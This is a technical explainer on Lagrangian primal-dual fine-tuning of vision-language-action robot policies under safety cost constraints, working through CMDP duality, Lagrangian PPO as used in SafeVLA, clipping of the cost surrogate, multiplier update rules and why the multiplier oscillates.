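# Lagrangian Primal-Dual Fine-Tuning of Large Pretrained Robot Policies

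## What is being trained, and what does the safety constraint say?

Lagrangian primal-dual fine-tuning trains a robot's control network by trial and error under a safety limit. The robot earns reward for finishing its task, and a separate measure, called cost, increases whenever it does something unsafe, such as knocking over a glass. Training looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the average cost within a set limit, and it adjusts how heavily to penalize cost along the way. The mathematics is decades old, but its use on large pretrained robot models is recent. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave one of the first demonstrations.

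### From images and words to motor commands

The networks being trained are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA takes in one or more camera images, an instruction in ordinary language ("put the mug in the sink") and usually the robot's joint positions, and outputs motor commands. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further to produce actions. The term VLA dates from RT-2, a 2023 Google model. Most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters, according to Kadam and Parsa's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), and those that handle objects usually output a "chunk", a short run of future actions, instead of one action at a time.

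In reinforcement learning terms, a VLA is a policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action a in a situation s, where s consists of the images, the instruction and the joint readings. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three designs for the last stage of a VLA, which determines how it represents these probabilities. Some VLAs divide each dimension of movement into bins and pick a bin the way a language model picks a word. Others predict continuous values directly. A third group starts from random noise and transforms it step by step into an action, which is called flow matching. Many of the safety tests below use π0.5, a flow-matching VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) notes that teams still widely use π0.5 as a base for fine-tuning more than a year after its release.

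Whatever the design, a VLA learns to move a robot mostly by imitation. People steer robots by remote control, and the network trains on the recordings: 970,000 episodes for the open model OpenVLA, about 10,000 hours for π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The standard loss is

loss = − average over demonstrations of Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the action the human took at step t. Each training step therefore raises the probability of what the human did in that situation. Nothing else enters the formula.

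### What imitation leaves out

No term in that loss refers to harm. Training of this kind reproduces the behaviour in the recordings but enforces nothing about safety once the robot is at work, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replayed existing VLAs' attempts at standard simulated tasks and checked them against physical limits, such as no contact above 200 newtons, no pushing a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres, and no tilting a carried object past 15 degrees. On LIBERO, a widely used set of tabletop tasks, fifteen policies finished more than 90% of their tasks but broke at least one limit in 18–28% of their episodes. On a harder set of kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful attempts were unsafe. In a collision test in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), the base π0.5 policy avoided collisions only 23.1%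 of the time.

Some of these violations are not caused by the policy. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful attempt by every policy violated a limit, which suggests that the task may be impossible to complete without a violation or that the limit is too strict for it. Fan and colleagues attribute the rest to training, which minimizes these models' error in the action or its endpoint but does not penalize contact force or spilled coffee.

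Imitating only safe demonstrations can make a policy safer, but many violations may remain. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 8,000 demonstrations that an automatic monitor had passed as safe. Before this extra training, π0.5 touched the task objects in 41% of its attempts and broke a safety rule in 54% of those. Afterwards, it touched them in 84% of its attempts and broke a rule in 21% of those. Across the models tested, 21–42% of the attempts that touched the objects were still unsafe, and adding more demonstrations of the same kind did not eliminate the violations. One plausible reason is that safe demonstrations contain no mistakes, so the network never gets a signal that some nearby alternative is bad.

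### Learning from trial and error

Reinforcement learning supplies that signal because the robot learns from its own attempts, including bad ones. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained VLA, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference policy. The model being trained then controls a robot, usually a simulated one, over many episodes. It needs variety among its attempts at the same task, and *ExToken* (2026) observes that this comes mostly from the policy randomly sampling actions from its probabilities.

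Practice varies in what earns reward and in which parts of the network change. *TEMPO* (2026) lists the main variants. One method, RIPT-VLA, rewards only success or failure at the end; VLA-RL uses a learned estimate of progress. SimpleVLA-RL updates every parameter, while VLA-RL updates only a small set of added ones. The underlying idea is the same in all of them, and it goes by the name of policy gradient:

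∇R = average over attempts of Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

R is the average reward per episode. ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make action aₜ more likely. Imitation uses the same term, with a weight of one on every action the human took. Here the policy chooses the actions, and each is weighted by its advantage, A.

The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the policy's average in that situation. Suppose the reward for finishing the task is 1, and the policy finishes 60% of the time from the robot's current state. If it finishes 80% of the time after reaching for the cup from the left, that reach has an advantage of 0.2, and the update makes it more likely. If it finishes 50% of the time after reaching from the right, that reach has an advantage of −0.1, and the update makes it less likely. The cost advantage is calculated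 the same way. If the policy accumulates an average cost of 1.5 from the current state, but 2.5 after reaching from the left, that reach has a cost advantage of +1.0, which counts against it.

The same movement can be good for the task and bad for safety, so the update needs a weight that sets how much one counts against the other. Most VLA training has no such weight because it leaves out safety cost. The effect is visible in two of the policies that Fan and colleagues tested on LIBERO, which had been trained with reinforcement learning for task performance. They finished 93.0% and 97.1% of their tasks but stayed within the safety limits in only 76.4% and 78.2% of episodes, no better than the policies trained only by imitation. When the same team instead trained π0.5 to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones, its safety rate on one group of tasks rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three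 training runs.

*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning can cope with unfamiliar scenes and instructions better than further imitation does, but that the training requires far more resources. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *OmniVLA-RL* (2026) describes as a policy-gradient method with a clipping term that keeps each update small.

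### Cost, budget and the average

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) brings safety in as a limit. An ordinary Markov decision process has situations, actions, a probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward rₜ at each step. A CMDP adds a cost cₜ at each step and a budget d. In the version with a single cost, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use, the problem is

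maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

with R(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] and C(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ].

E denotes an average over episodes, which for a VLA also means over scenes and instructions. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps a little less weight. The calculations in the rest of this section use γ = 1, so C(π) is the average total cost of an episode.

The formula does not define what counts as cost, so someone has to decide. Zhang and colleagues charge one unit for each time step that breaks a rule about the robot's behavior. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) computes graded damage from contact forces, heat and spilled liquid, and subtracts it from each object's health score. Fan and colleagues found that when a robot exceeds a force limit on LIBERO, the longest stretch above it typically lasts a single control step, whereas a bystander object pushed out of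 place typically stays displaced for 40 steps or more. If each step over a limit costs one unit, a violent blow therefore adds only about one-fortieth as much cost as nudging an object out of place.

Suppose a robot can carry a cup along either of two routes. The quick route always succeeds, so its reward is 1.0, and it has a cost of 5. On the careful route, the robot sometimes runs out of time, so the average reward is 0.7, and the cost is 1. The cost budget is 2.

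Taking the quick route every time breaks the budget. Taking the careful route every time respects it and leaves half of it unused. A policy may also randomize. If it takes the quick route with probability p, then

R = 0.7 + 0.3p and C = 1 + 4p.

The budget requires 1 + 4p ≤ 2, so p can be at most 0.25. Reward grows with p, so the best permitted policy takes the quick route 25% of the time and earns 0.775.

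The constraint limits only the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed the budget. In the example's solution, one episode in four has a cost of 5, two and a half times the budget, yet the policy satisfies the constraint exactly. A policy with no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 200 in the hundredth also averages 2. A policy can also stay within the budget even if every episode includes a violation. Both routes in the example always incur some cost, so the optimal policy for this CMDP has a safe success rate (the share of episodes that finish the task with no violation) of zero.

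### The multiplier

To solve the problem, one folds the constraint into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ sets how much reward each unit of cost offsets. The formula can be read as a game in which the policy is chosen to maximize L and λ is chosen to minimize it. If the policy exceeds the budget, increasing λ without limit drives L towards minus infinity. For a policy within the budget, L is lowest when the penalty term is zero, which leaves just the reward. Maximizing this worst-case L therefore means maximizing reward within the budget, which is the original problem.

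The solution is a saddle point, a pair of policy and multiplier where changing only the policy cannot raise L and changing only the multiplier cannot lower it. At this point, either the policy uses the entire budget or the multiplier is zero because the budget does not limit the policy. In optimization terms, the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier is the dual variable. Primal-dual training alternates between updating the two.

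For the two routes the Lagrangian works out as

L = 0.7 + λ + p (0.3 − 4λ).

The bracket is the slope of L in p, and it does not depend on p. When λ is below 0.3/4 = 0.075, the slope is positive, so taking the quick route more often raises L, and p rises to 1. Above 0.075 the slope is negative and p falls to 0. The table gives each route's reward after subtracting λ times its cost.

| Multiplier λ | Quick route (1.0 − 5λ) | Careful route (0.7 − λ) | Best response | Average cost |
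|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.700 | always quick | 5 |
| 0.070 | 0.650 | 0.630 | always quick | 5 |
| 0.075 | 0.625 | 0.625 | any mixture | anywhere from 1 to 5 |
| 0.080 | 0.600 | 0.620 | always careful | 1 |

At the optimal multiplier, 0.075, the two routes tie, so every mixture of them scores 0.625 after the penalty. This includes the right mixture, which takes the quick route 25% of the time, and the one that always takes the quick route and exceeds the budget by a factor of 2.5. Fixing the penalty weight at its optimal value therefore gives the policy no reason to settle on 25%. If the weight is slightly too low, the policy always takes the quick route, and if it is slightly too high, the policy always takes the other.

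### When the dual problem has the same answer

In practice, training runs the game in the reverse order. It improves the policy for the current multiplier λ and then adjusts λ. In effect, this solves the dual problem, which is to find the λ that minimizes the policy's best achievable L. For the two routes, the best achievable L is 1.0 − 3λ when λ is below 0.075 and 0.7 + λ when λ is above it. The minimum is 0.775, at λ = 0.075, which equals the best permitted reward.

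The dual value can be higher than the true optimum but never lower, and the difference is called the duality gap. There is no gap here because the robot can randomize between routes. If it had to commit to one route for good, the best permitted reward would drop to 0.7, because only the careful route fits the budget. The dual value would stay at 0.775, leaving a gap of 0.075.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the same thing happens in general, provided that rewards and costs per step are bounded and some policy meets the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). Slater's condition is usually easy to satisfy, since a robot that stands still breaks nothing, but it fails for a budget of exactly zero because no policy can have negative cost. The proof describes a policy by how often it visits each pair of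 situation and action. Reward and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies also belongs to some policy. The problem is therefore linear in the frequencies, even though it is non-convex in the policy itself.

The theorem covers all conceivable policies, however, and a neural network with finitely many parameters can represent only some of them. For that case Paternain and colleagues bound the shortfall. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every situation, the dual value falls short of the true optimum by at most

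(B₀ + λB) · ε / (1 − γ)

where B₀ and B are the largest possible reward and cost per step and λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε, but with γ = 0.99 the last factor multiplies it by 100. They tested this on a grid world with a short unsafe bridge and a longer safe one. When they solved for the best policy exactly at each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per multiplier update it closed more slowly, and with coarser policies, which had to treat neighbouring cells alike, it grew.

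For a VLA, the bound offers some reassurance but no usable number, because nobody can compute ε for a network with seven billion parameters. Paternain and colleagues caution that commonly used networks often output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, and so cannot approximate every policy. A VLA whose action stage picks among bins can put 25% on "left" and 75% on "right". A VLA that outputs one mean with some spread around it cannot express that choice, and might well aim between the two routes, where there may be an obstacle.

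Two of the theorem's other assumptions fit robots poorly. The first is that the policy can depend on the full state of the world, but a camera captures only part of it and, as Kadam and Parsa note, most VLAs act only on the current observation. The second is that the dynamics are known and fixed. If a policy must satisfy the constraint under a range of possible dynamics, as one might want for a robot that moves from a simulator to a real kitchen, the duality gap can be positive. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap disappears only when the range shrinks to a single value.

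Even when the duality gap is exactly zero, the dual problem gives the optimal value but not necessarily the policy the robot needs. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the tie between the two routes does not depend on the particular numbers. For any fixed multiplier, some deterministic policy is optimal, but the constrained problem often has only randomized solutions. When that happens, several policies must tie at the optimal multiplier, and the multiplier alone does not identify which of them solves the constrained problem. In the paper's example, an agent must spend at least one-third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in another, and every policy scores the same at the optimal multipliers.

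They can guarantee only that, if the multiplier keeps adjusting and the policy keeps responding, the constraint holds on average over the whole run, with near-optimal reward. In the two-route case, the policy alternates between taking the quick route for a while and the careful route for longer, so about a quarter of all episodes take the quick route. Someone who stops training at an arbitrary moment and deploys the current network may get either the quick policy or the careful one.

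## How does one round of Lagrangian PPO update a robot policy?

Each round of Lagrangian PPO updates both the policy and the multiplier λ. First, the current policy controls a set of simulated robots for a short time. The training program then changes the policy slightly, towards more reward and less cost. It also raises λ if the average cost was above the budget and lowers it if the average was below.

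SafeVLA adapts this loop from *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trained a language model to give answers with a high reward score while limiting a second score for cost. In *Safe RLHF*, both scores came only at the last word of an answer. SafeVLA keeps the form of the loss but gives the robot a reward and a cost at every step. Its formulas also omit the terms that keep the language model close to its earlier training.

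### Recording reward and cost

SafeVLA trains with 32 simulated robots, four on each of eight GPUs. Each robot takes 128 steps per round, so a round collects 32 × 128 = 4,096 steps. Training ran for 15 million steps, or about 3,660 rounds, on the two simpler tasks, finding an object and picking one up. The task that combines the two took 25 million steps, or about 6,100 rounds. An episode can last up to 600 steps, and one of that length spans about five rounds, so a round mostly contains parts of episodes.

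For each step, the program stores the images, the instruction, the chosen action, the probability the policy gave that action, the reward and the cost. SafeVLA's robot has 20 possible actions, such as moving its base by 20 centimetres or turning its gripper by 10 degrees, so the probability is one of 20 numbers the network outputs.

The cost of a step is a sum over five safety rules:

cₜ = c₁(sₜ, aₜ) + … + c₅(sₜ, aₜ)

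Each term is 1 if the step breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. Two of the rules can be checked from a single step. The robot must not touch anything on a list of dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove, and it must not collide with things while in a tight corner. The program identifies a corner by comparing the number of nearby points on the map that the robot can reach with the number it cannot.

Zhang and colleagues call the remaining rules trajectory-level because they depend on a sequence of steps in the episode. The robot breaks them by hitting an obstacle that it saw earlier but can no longer see, by disturbing fragile objects next to the one it is handling, or by making a precariously placed object fall. The simulator identifies precariously placed objects by pushing every object with a force of 0.2 newtons and checking which ones move. Each violation adds a cost of 1 at the last step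 of the sequence.

This way of counting gives more weight to some rules than others. A robot that keeps bumping into the walls of a corner adds to the total cost at every collision, while a falling knife adds one unit once. In the pretrained policy's episodes, corners accounted for 7.45 of an average total cost of 13.28, and precarious objects for 0.35. The method's general form has a separate multiplier for each constraint, but the training formulas sum all five costs under a single λ. A policy could therefore meet the budget by avoiding corners, even if it touched more stoves.

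### Two critics and two advantages

To calculate an advantage, the program needs an estimate of what usually happens from a given situation. That is the job of a critic, a network that predicts the total discounted reward still to come. Lagrangian PPO adds a cost critic, which predicts the total discounted cost still to come. Both learn by regression. The loss, which *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives for an ordinary reward critic, is

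critic loss = ½ · average of (V(sₜ) − Gₜ)²

where V is the critic's prediction and Gₜ is an estimate of the future reward or cost based on the steps that followed. Imitation learning does not need a critic, so both critics have to learn their predictions during fine-tuning, and the early advantages are correspondingly unreliable.

The standard way to turn predictions into advantages is generalized advantage estimation (GAE). For cost, it starts from the error in the critic's prediction at each step:

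δₜ = cₜ + γVᶜ(sₜ₊₁) − Vᶜ(sₜ)

Suppose the cost critic predicts 1.5 before a step, the step costs 1, and the critic predicts 1.2 afterwards. With γ = 0.99, the error is 1 + 0.99 × 1.2 − 1.5 = 0.688, so the step went 0.688 worse than predicted. The cost advantage adds up these errors from the current step onwards, with shrinking weights:

Aᶜₜ = δₜ + (γκ)δₜ₊₁ + (γκ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Papers usually write κ as λ, the same symbol as the multiplier, but the two are unrelated. At κ = 0, the estimate relies on the critic for everything after the next step. At κ = 1, it uses all the costs recorded afterwards, which vary a lot by chance. SafeVLA uses κ = 0.95. The reward advantage Aʳ is computed with the same formulas, using rewards and the reward critic instead of costs and the cost critic.

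In practice, the critics are always slightly out of date when the advantages are calculated, because they learned from earlier rounds. For example, the algorithm in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), a related constrained method, calculates the advantages, then updates the policy, and then fits the critics to the new data.

### Blame for a delayed collision

Assigning a violation's cost to its last step makes it hard to find the action that caused the violation. For example, the robot might turn into a gap that is too narrow at step 40, then hit a stool that has dropped out of view at step 60. The one unit of cost is recorded only at step 60.

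If the cost critic still predicts zero everywhere, the only nonzero error is the one at step 60. An action k steps earlier gets a cost advantage of (0.99 × 0.95)ᵏ = 0.9405ᵏ. The action at step 59 gets 0.94, the one at step 50 gets 0.54, and the mistaken turn at step 40 gets 0.29. If the mistake had come 50 steps before the collision, it would have received only 0.05.

Over many episodes this partly corrects itself, because the harmless moves also occur in episodes without a collision, while the turn into the gap usually leads to one. A good cost critic speeds up the correction considerably. If its prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.8 when the robot enters the gap, the error at that step is 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.69, so most of the cost is attributed to the turn. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, likewise write that the cost critic can propagate the cost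 of an observed collision back to the situations that preceded it.

However, the critic can do this only if it can predict the danger from its inputs. If a stool is out of view, the critic has to use earlier images. SafeVLA's policy network takes in the last 100 steps, which should cover many such cases. The boundaries between rounds are also a difficulty, because if the turn falls at the end of one 128-step piece and the collision at the start of the next, only the critic's prediction at the boundary connects them.

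Zhang and colleagues list the final-step rule as a limitation of their method and propose better credit assignment as future work. They chose the rule to avoid the bias that hand-designed signals can introduce. For example, spreading the unit of cost over the whole stretch would assign some of it directly to the turn, but also to every harmless step in between.

### Limiting the change in the policy

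The simplest update would follow the policy gradient once and discard the batch. Simulated experience is expensive, though, and SafeVLA's settings repeat the update four times on each batch. After the first change, the stored actions no longer come from quite the same policy, so PPO weights each of them by a ratio:

ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π_old is the policy that collected the batch. A ratio of 1.25 means that the action is now 25% more likely than it was then. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced PPO, uses this ratio in the following objective, called the clipped surrogate:

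Sʳ = average of min(ρₜAʳₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aʳₜ)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. SafeVLA sets ε to 0.1. If an action had a probability of 0.20 when the robot chose it, this range corresponds to new probabilities from 0.18 to 0.22. If the action's advantage is positive, the surrogate grows with the probability up to 0.22 and is flat above that. If the advantage is negative, the surrogate grows as the probability falls to 0.18 and is flat below that. Where the surrogate is flat, its gradient is zero, so the action stops affecting the update.

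The minimum matters when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. If the probability of a good action has dropped to 0.15, the unclipped product is the smaller of the two, so the gradient still pushes the probability back up. Because of the minimum, the surrogate never exceeds the unclipped objective, so it is a pessimistic estimate of the improvement.

Clipping does not guarantee that an action's probability stays within its range. The policy uses the same network parameters in every situation, so an update that makes sense in one kitchen can push a probability far outside its range in another. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that clipping limits only the incentive for large changes and is not a safety guarantee.

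### Weighing reward against cost

With the signs reversed so that higher is better, the objective that Zhang and colleagues print in their appendix is

S = (Sʳ − λSᶜ) / (1 + λ)

where Sᶜ is the same clipped surrogate with the cost advantage in place of the reward advantage. Each policy update changes the parameters θ in the direction that increases it:

θ ← θ + η/(1 + λ) · ∇(Sʳ − λSᶜ)

The policy's learning rate η is 0.00002, and the critics use the same rate. Many PPO programs add an entropy bonus to keep the policy's actions varied, but SafeVLA sets the weight of this term to zero.

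Dividing by 1 + λ limits the size of the update because the weight on reward, 1/(1 + λ), and the weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), always add up to one. The reach from the left in the previous section, which had a reward advantage of 0.2 and a cost advantage of 1.0, illustrates the effect.

| λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | +0.199 |
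| 0.2 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.400 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.909 | −0.891 |

Without the division, the last value would be −9.8, and the gradient would be eleven times as large. A learning rate that worked at the start of training could then be far too high once λ had grown. The division does not change the gradient's direction at a given λ, so the break-even point remains at 0.2. With the division, a large λ reduces the influence of reward as well as increasing that of cost. SafeVLA also scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds 0.5. If the gradient exceeds that limit both with and without the division, the two versions produce the same gradient after scaling.

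Some programs also rescale advantages to a standard spread. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in training that compares groups of attempts, reward and cost should each be rescaled before λ combines them. Otherwise the rescaling factor depends on λ, so changing one multiplier also shifts the balance between the reward and the other constraints.

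### A problem with clipping the cost separately

The printed objective uses a minimum in both surrogates. That is right for reward, which training maximizes, but wrong for cost, which it minimizes. For a costly action, with Aᶜ > 0, the cost surrogate simplifies to

min(ρAᶜ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᶜ) = Aᶜ · min(ρ, 1 + ε)

Training subtracts λ times this quantity. As long as ρ is below 1 + ε, making the action less likely improves the objective, even when ρ is already below 1 − ε. Above 1 + ε the expression is constant, so its gradient is zero. The cost term therefore does not correct a costly action that has already become more than 1 + ε times as likely.

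Safe actions, with Aᶜ < 0, have the opposite problem. Their surrogate is Aᶜ · max(ρ, 1 − ε), so the cost term keeps raising their probability past 1 + ε times its old value, but doesn't raise it if it has fallen below 1 − ε times that value.

The remedy is to use a maximum for cost. *CSPO* (2026), another constrained method based on PPO, uses a minimum in its reward surrogate and a maximum in its cost surrogate, which makes the estimate pessimistic about both. The table compares the minimum and the maximum for a costly action with an old probability of 0.20 and ε = 0.1.

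| New probability | Ratio | Effect of the cost term with a minimum | Effect with a maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.75 | lowers it further | none |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | lowers it | lowers it |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | none | lowers it |

A different solution is to combine the advantages first and clip once:

A = (Aʳ − λAᶜ) / (1 + λ)

S = average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

This is ordinary PPO with a different advantage, so the minimum is correct again. For example, at λ = 1, the reach from the left might rise in probability from 0.20 to 0.25 because of updates for other situations, giving a ratio of 1.25. In the printed version, the reward term is flat because its advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1.1, and the cost term is flat for the reason given above. The reach gets no correction from its own data while the ratio stays above 1.1. In the combined version, its advantage is −0.4,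 so the unclipped product is the smaller one and the gradient lowers the probability.

The harm from the printed version depends on how often ratios leave the range. Every ratio is 1 at the start of each round, so both versions have the same gradient there. With four updates per batch and a low learning rate, many ratios probably stay close to 1. The unlimited push on costly actions also weakens as they become rarer. The gradient of ρ is ρ · ∇ log π, so an action at half its old probability gets half the weight. The missing correction seems more serious, since it affects exactly those costly actions that have become more likely.

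SafeVLA's training program probably does not use the loss as printed. Zhang and colleagues name two software frameworks, AllenAct and OmniSafe. The Lagrangian PPO code in OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, calculates (Aʳ − λAᶜ)/(1 + λ) and passes the result to the ordinary PPO loss. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another such library, shows the same calculation. The instructions in Zhang and colleagues' code repository set the budget and the number of simulated robots but do not describe the loss. If the program follows OmniSafe here, the model was trained with the combined advantage, and the flaw is only in the paper. A reimplementation based on the appendix still needs to replace the minimum in the cost term or combine the advantages before clipping.

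### Updating the multiplier

The last part of the round changes λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

C is the measured average cost per episode, d is the budget and α is the dual step size. The floor at zero is necessary because a negative multiplier would reward the robot for incurring cost.

For the object-finding task, Zhang and colleagues set the budget d to 2.32. This is 20% of 11.6, the average cost at which FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes the same kind of model for task success alone, settled. C is the undiscounted total cost of an episode, whereas the cost advantages discount future costs. A violation 200 steps after an action has a discount weight of only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, so in long episodes the policy update gives delayed consequences less weight than the budget does.

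SafeVLA starts with λ = 0.001 and uses α = 0.035. If the policy begins with an average cost of 12, the excess is 12 − 2.32 = 9.68, and the first update adds 0.035 × 9.68 ≈ 0.34 to λ. This raises λ above 0.2, where the reach from the left stops being worthwhile. If the cost stayed at 12, λ would pass 1 after three updates.

Instead of applying this rule directly, many programs pass the excess cost to Adam, an optimizer that divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. When the excess is steady, the two cancel, so λ changes by about α per update regardless of how large the excess is. Starting from a cost of 12, Adam would add 0.035 to λ in the first round, about a tenth as much as the plain rule. λ would pass 0.2 after six updates and 1 after 29. With an excess of 0.1, Adam's first step would still be 0.035, while the plain rule would add 0.0035.

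| Excess cost in the first round | Plain rule adds | Adam adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0035 | about 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.035 | about 0.035 |
| 9.68 | 0.34 | about 0.035 |

SafeVLA's appendix gives the plain update rule, but its settings suggest Adam. SafePO uses Adam for the multiplier, and its example has the same initial value (0.001) and step size (0.035) as SafeVLA. In that example, the average cost is 50 and the budget is 25, so the plain rule would add 0.875 to the multiplier in one update. OmniSafe lets the user choose the optimizer by name, and Tetteh and Fleming, who trained with it, include the Adam step in their formula. A dual step size copied from one paper to another can therefore have a quite different effect if the optimizer differs.

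The difference matters because, as Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the effectiveness of Lagrangian methods depends crucially on the choice of λ. In SafeVLA's first round, the plain rule would multiply λ by about 340, while Adam would multiply it by about 36. A practical advantage of Adam is that its steps barely depend on the unit of cost. If someone counted every violation as ten units and raised the budget to match, the plain rule would take steps ten times as large, even though the policy would need a λ only one-tenth as large. However, Adam's running average can keep λ rising for a while after the cost has fallen below the budget, which can make λ start oscillating.

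*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the language-model method to models that also take images, updates the logarithm of λ instead:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλC

with C measured relative to the limit. Under this rule λ can never reach zero, so it needs no floor. It also hardly moves when it is small. With SafeVLA's starting value, step size and excess cost, the first update would raise λ by 0.03%, so a method that uses the logarithmic rule needs a much larger starting value.

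Programs also differ in when a new λ takes effect. In SafeVLA's formulas, the policy update uses the old λ, and the new one applies from the next round. OmniSafe updates λ first, so the policy update reflects the latest measurement. Over 3,660 rounds, a delay of one round probably matters little.

Measuring C can add a longer delay. Safe RLHF estimates C with a moving average, and OmniSafe takes it from a log that averages the last 100 completed episodes, according to Tetteh and Fleming. With 4,096 steps per round and episodes of up to 600 steps, as few as seven episodes may finish in a round. An average over only seven would be noisy, but 100 episodes could span about 15 rounds. By the time λ responds, the policy would have been updated about 60 times since the oldest of those episodes.

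## Why does the multiplier oscillate and the cost overshoot its budget?

The multiplier λ is a running total. Ignoring the floor at zero, the plain update rule adds up to

λ = starting value + α × (sum of all excess costs so far)

where the excess cost in a round is g = C − d, the average cost minus the budget. As long as cost is above the budget, λ keeps rising, even if cost is already falling fast. It peaks at the moment cost gets back to the budget. The penalty is then at its heaviest, so cost keeps falling, and λ comes down only as unused budget builds up. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, describe the result as repeated cycles in which training first ignores the constraint and then enforces it beyond the required level.

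### A toy model of the cycle

Suppose that at some multiplier λ* the pull of reward and the push of the penalty balance. Below λ* cost rises, above it cost falls, and the speed is proportional to the gap:

dg/dt = −a(λ − λ*)

dλ/dt = αg

Time t counts updates. Take α = 0.035, SafeVLA's dual step size, and a = 0.2, an invented value, which means that a λ 0.5 too low makes the average cost rise by 0.1 per update. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

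d²g/dt² = −aα · g

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring, so cost follows a sine wave with a period of 2π/√(aα) = 2π/√0.007, or about 75 updates. The table shows one cycle for λ* = 0.5 and a budget of 2.32, starting with cost at the budget and λ at zero.

| Update | Average cost | λ | State of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.32 | 0 | cost rising fastest |
| 19 | 3.52 | 0.5 | cost at its peak |
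| 38 | 2.32 | 1.0 | cost falling fastest |
| 56 | 1.12 | 0.5 | cost at its lowest |
| 75 | 2.32 | 0 | the cycle starts again |

The multiplier λ lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. The cost peaks at about 50% over budget when λ first reaches its correct value, λ*. By the time the cost falls back to the budget, λ has risen to twice λ*. The oscillation doesn't die down, because αg² + a(λ − λ*)² stays constant as the error moves back and forth between the cost and the multiplier.

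Delays make the oscillation worse. In the toy model, the one-round lag in SafeVLA's printed formulas makes each swing about 30% larger than the one before, whereas updating λ first, as OmniSafe does, keeps the swings the same size. If λ responds to costs that are on average seven rounds old, as they would be in a log covering 15 rounds, the swings grow about fivefold per cycle until they hit the floor at zero. Even a one-round delay is therefore harmless only if something else in training damps the swings.

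Adam changes the speed of the cycle but does not remove it. If the excess is typically 10 units, λ moves a tenth as fast as it would without Adam, and the period grows to about 240 updates. Sohrabi and colleagues conclude that neither momentum nor Adam reliably fixes the problem. On a small classification task, several popular optimizers failed to settle on the right multipliers, even with the best settings from a grid search.

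### The oscillator equation

The toy model is a special case of a result from the 1980s. Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, studied neural networks that minimize a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. For a robot policy, x is the network's parameters, f is the reward with its sign reversed, and g is the excess cost. In the notation of Stooke and colleagues, who build on this analysis, the parameters move downhill on the Lagrangian while the multiplier adds up the excess:

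dx/dt = −∇f − λ∇g

dλ/dt = αg

To see how the two interact, differentiate the first equation with respect to time. As x moves, ∇f changes at the rate ∇²f · dx/dt, where ∇²f is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how f curves. The term λ∇g changes for two reasons: ∇g changes as x moves, and λ itself grows at the rate αg. Collecting the terms gives

d²x/dt² + A · dx/dt + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

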